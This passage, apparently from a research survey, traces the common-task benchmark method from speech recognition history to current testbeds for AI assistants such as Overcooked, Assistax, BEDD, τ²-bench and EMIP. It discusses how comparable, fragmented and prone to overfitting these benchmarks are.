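*Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, describes how the field began to measure its performance. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, complained that researchers built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything, and called such work "an experience, not an experiment". Most American companies and universities then left speech recognition or kept to very limited problems. Jelinek's group at IBM continued, and compared its algorithms by scoring them automatically on fixed data.

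In 1986 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a new speech programme under Charles Wayne on the same principle. Every group received the same training and test material and used the same scoring rule. Liberman calls this the common task method. Some researchers said the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten, but the method gave newcomers a well-defined problem and the data to work on it, and the groups came to share goals and assumptions. Steady improvements in scores also helped justify funding for decades, even without a product that everyone wanted. By 2010 many small gains had added up to speech recognition and machine translation that worked for many purposes.

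Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding the field back.

This history supports the claim but can't prove it. Liberman admired the method and couldn't compare the field with a similar one that didn't use it. Some of the progress may also have come from much faster computers and far more recorded speech, which became available over the same decades. The most convincing part of the account is the accumulation of small gains. A 1% improvement that is easy to see on a shared test would be almost impossible to see if every group used its own.

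Speech recognition can be tested on a file of recordings, but a recorded player can't react to an assistant, so a shared benchmark for assistants needs a shared partner as well as shared data. Assistax tries to provide one by publishing its simulated humans, and Dizdarević and colleagues do so for Hanabi by running human models on a server. The risk of sharing a partner is that the whole field trains its assistants to help the same program.

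*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) makes the more modest claim that standard tests can be a useful first step before researchers try a method where mistakes are expensive or dangerous. This claim is easier to accept for assistance algorithms because it requires only that a test rule out bad methods.

### The same name for different tests

Scores are comparable only if researchers have run the same test. Milani and colleagues recount, for example, that many papers claimed to have solved ObtainDiamond, an older Minecraft task with a reward function. But often the agent had access to the full state of the game instead of the screen, or its designers had used their own knowledge of Minecraft to simplify its choice of actions. Others simplified the game's mechanics. Each change may be reasonable for a particular experiment, but a reader who sees two scores for ObtainDiamond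 can't assume that the higher one belongs to the better algorithm.

BEDD therefore comes with five rules:

- Agents may use only the images on the screen.
- Nobody may modify the environments.
- Researchers may simplify the actions if they do so for every method they compare.
- They must test on a published list of eleven worlds per task and rate the results with TrueSkill.
- People must make the final judgments.

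These rules would prevent most of the confusion over ObtainDiamond, but they leave two gaps. The test worlds are public, so a team could train on them undetected. An organiser could keep the worlds secret, but would then have to run every test. Unlike the original contests, the rules also don't limit computing power or training data, so a higher score may only reflect more of either.

Results from identical environments aren't always comparable, as the conflicting studies of self-play in Overcooked and the three versions of GAIL showed. A benchmark also needs shared reference code for the standard algorithms. Without it, a researcher can appear to make progress by comparing a new method with a poor implementation of an old one.

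Researchers who share a benchmark can also overfit to it, as may have happened with Hanabi and Overcooked in research on cooperation. Faster simulation increases this risk because researchers can try thousands more settings on the same few tasks. But sharing a benchmark also makes it worthwhile to look for its faults. When Gessler and colleagues found that poor state coverage explained many failures in Overcooked, this mattered for years of earlier work by other groups. If each group had used its own game, a similar fault in one game might have gone unnoticed.

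### How far assistance research has come

Nobody appears to have measured whether a shared benchmark has sped up research on assistance. The only evidence is a few indirect cases, which support different conclusions.

Overcooked comes closest to the speech programme. Researchers have tested dozens of methods in the same few kitchen layouts, and newcomers can start from existing code. But the players usually share a known goal. MBAG has a hidden goal, but few people outside the original team seem to have used it. BASALT offered data, prizes and an official ranking, yet few teams tried anything new. So a shared testbed doesn't create a research community by itself.

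Scores on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service assistants, have risen quickly since 2025, and many companies report them. The benchmark may therefore be the closest thing this field has to a common task. The rise shows that the benchmark can track progress, but it doesn't show that the benchmark caused any, because the language models behind these assistants also improved at mathematics, programming and other tasks over the same period.

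Speeding up one part of an evaluation may also save little time overall. Suppose an experiment needs 10 hours of simulation and 30 hours of work by human judges. A simulator that is 412 times as fast reduces the total from 40 hours to just over 30. Simulator speed matters a great deal for assistants that learn in simulation, as in Assistax, but less for those that talk to people or language models, because most of the waiting then happens outside the simulator.

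In 2026, research is still spread across many testbeds. Hinckeldey and colleagues compare Assistax with eight related benchmarks and find that none has a standard procedure for testing with unfamiliar partners, although they leave out Overcooked and Hanabi. McDonald and Gonzalez compare their tools with five other libraries for building environments and four other platforms for experiments with people. One of those platforms, CrowdPlay, lost its support in 2025. Overcooked has at least five versions: the original, OvercookedV2, CoGrid's copy, and those in the libraries JaxMARL and Melting Pot.

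New projects that aim to unify the field also add to the number of environments. Terao, Sagara and colleagues (2026), in *EMIP*, present a Minecraft platform where several people and several AI agents can talk and act at the same time. They list the families of environments that cooperation research already uses, which are Minecraft, Overcooked, and the household and physics simulators Habitat, VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld. Their platform is meant to support most of the same kinds of task. It also lets people and agents speak over each other, which the Multi-User Gymnasium doesn't support. But Terao and colleagues give examples of its use instead of a fixed set of tasks and scores, so two groups could both adopt it and still have no comparable results.

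Some of this variety is useful, because feeding someone and helping them build a house require different skills. But it also means that few results build on each other. A researcher who wanted an assistant to infer a hidden goal, train quickly and then talk to real people would need MBAG's blueprints, Assistax's speed and EMIP's speech, which no existing testbed combines.
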